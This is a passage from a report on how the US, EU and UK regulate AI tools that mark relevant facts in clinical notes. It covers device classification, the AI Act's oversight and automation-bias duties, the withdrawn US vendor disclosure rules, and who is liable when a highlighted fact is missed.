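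The rules for generated summaries are less settled. FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can meet the third criterion, but its guidance does not cover language models separately. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October (FDA, 2026). The paper is not draft guidance and does not change policy, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

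### Device rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment. It has no exemption for software that lets a professional check the basis for its output. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled under the previous law that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. Notices that the US exempts can therefore need device certification in the EU.

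Guidance from the EU's device authorities leaves out software that only stores, transmits or does a simple search of records, so marking every mention of a drug would normally fall outside the rules. Software that predicts death or ranks patients for urgent care would fall inside. The regulation then assigns a class according to the harm that a decision based on the software could cause:

| Possible effect of the decision | Class |
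|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| Other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Software that informs no such decision and monitors no bodily process | I |

An independent body must assess products in class IIa or higher before they are sold. Read literally, the table would put a lot of ICU software in class III, since a wrong decision in intensive care can easily be fatal. The authorities' guidance is less strict and also considers how strongly the software influences the decision. Makers and assessors can reasonably disagree about which class a highlight belongs in.

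### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an independent assessment, so most regulated note-marking software would qualify. The software's maker will have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and give users instructions that state the software's accuracy and limits. Hospitals that use the software will have to assign oversight to trained people and monitor how it works.

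Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, ignore or override its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. It does not require the maker to show that people avoid this bias. Even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with wrong advice. A maker might comply by adding a warning to the manual, but a reader study with planted errors would be far better evidence that people avoid the bias.

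These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for high-risk AI in regulated products. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* names medical devices among these products. For the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the duties apply from 2 December 2027.

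Annex III of the EU AI Act includes systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare. It is unclear whether this covers systems that rank patients already in an ICU. If it does, the maker could have to meet the earlier compliance date as well as the later one. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, software with a medical purpose also counts as a medical device under regulations from 2002. These regulations are based on older EU law and often put software in a lower class than the current EU rules do. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is still considering what the rules for AI should be, according to its *Regulation of AI in healthcare*.

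The MHRA set up a commission to advise on AI regulation. Of the 761 responses to its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient (HTN, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). The respondents chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of the public or of clinicians. According to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, the core criticism is that the framework was designed for static products. That criticism is fair, since a supplier can replace a language model overnight.

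The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. They include more transparency for the people who use AI devices. The recommendations are advisory, and the government has not yet responded (MHRA, 2026).

### What US record-system vendors must disclose

A separate US rule applies to vendors of federally certified record systems that supply predictive tools. Since January 2025, they have had to make 31 facts about each tool available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of these facts, including who paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, how well it performs and how the vendor will monitor it. The rule also requires vendors to manage each tool's risks.

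The rule defines predictive tools broadly. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition as covering technology that supports decisions using models that learn relationships from training data and produce a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". A model trained to mark relevant sentences fits this definition because it classifies text, but a fixed list of drug names does not.

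The health department's technology office (ONC) published a rule on 28 October 2026 that removes both requirements. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December, so the old duties still apply until then. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that vendors will also no longer have to review and update this information regularly.

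ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The first point is probably true. But a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some pointed out that the disclosures' main readers are the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. In a letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. Nonalgorithmic also argues that many decision-support tools are outside FDA's review, so relying on FDA leaves them with little federal scrutiny.

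FDA's exemption partly fills this gap. FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by describing the software's inputs, training data and validation results in plain language. A vendor that claims the exemption should therefore have most of the old disclosures ready. But the guidance is not binding, and the descriptions it recommends are meant for the user at the screen. A hospital's safest course is to write the 31 facts into the purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic suggests, and to ask for them again with every update.

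### Who answers for a missed fact

Suppose the software leaves "rash and wheeze after ceftriaxone" unmarked, a doctor then prescribes ceftriaxone, and the patient has a severe reaction. The general principles of negligence are well established, though the details differ between countries and between US states.

The clinician has to act as a reasonably careful colleague would in the same situation. Checking for allergies before prescribing an antibiotic is ordinary care, so "the software didn't mark it" would be a weak defence. The patient also has to show that the failure caused the harm.

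The hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, although many physicians in US hospitals are not employees. It can also be negligent itself. If it bought the software so that residents could skip unmarked text, never measured how much relevant text the software left unmarked, or kept the marks on after monitoring showed that recall had dropped, a patient's lawyer would have a good argument that the hospital made the decisive mistake.

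The vendor's liability is the least settled in the United States. Courts there have disagreed about whether software is a "product". If it is, its maker would be liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Contracts often limit what a hospital can recover from a vendor. Whether software is regulated as a medical device doesn't settle who is liable, since exempt software can be defective and a certified device can be used carelessly.

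A new EU directive will make European law clearer by explicitly treating software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless, and courts will be able to order the maker to disclose evidence. It is less clear what counts as a defect in software known to be imperfect. One missed allergy may not prove a defect if the vendor stated that the marks cover 80% of critical facts, but the case would be much stronger if the software skipped every note written on a new template.

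### Does a log of marks change what a clinician should have read?

No court appears to have ruled on this for marks in notes, so any answer is legal opinion. Doctors have never had a legal duty to read every word of a patient's notes, which could take hours for a new ICU patient. Responsibility depends on whether a careful colleague would have looked where the fact was recorded, and a log of marks doesn't directly change that.

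The log does change what each side can prove. If it shows that "rash and wheeze after ceftriaxone" was yellow on the doctor's screen, the doctor can hardly argue that the line was too hard to find. If the line was unmarked, that doesn't excuse the doctor, but some of the blame could shift to a hospital that had told staff to rely on the marks. The log can also clear someone who would otherwise seem to have ignored a warning, such as the resident in the earlier example, who read the notes ten minutes before the nurse's line about a newly confused patient was marked at 5:50.

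The standard of care may gradually change as practice changes, because courts look at what careful clinicians usually do. If most ICU staff come to use the marks to decide what to read, a doctor who skips unmarked text may seem less careless than today, and one who ignores marked text may seem more careless. That would be worrying if staff had adopted the habit because it saves time, before anyone had shown it to be safe.

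Logs could also give vendors a reason to mark more text if they expect to be blamed for every unmarked fact. Marking more text moves the responsibility back to the reader. CARE marked 62% of its source text to keep its misses within a set limit, and a vendor's lawyers might prefer an even higher share. Hospitals can counter this by setting both a minimum precision and a minimum recall in the contract.

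The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but negligence claims often arrive later. A useful log would record the version of the note and of the software, which marks were on the screen and when, and who opened the note. Even that log would not show whether anyone had read the note.
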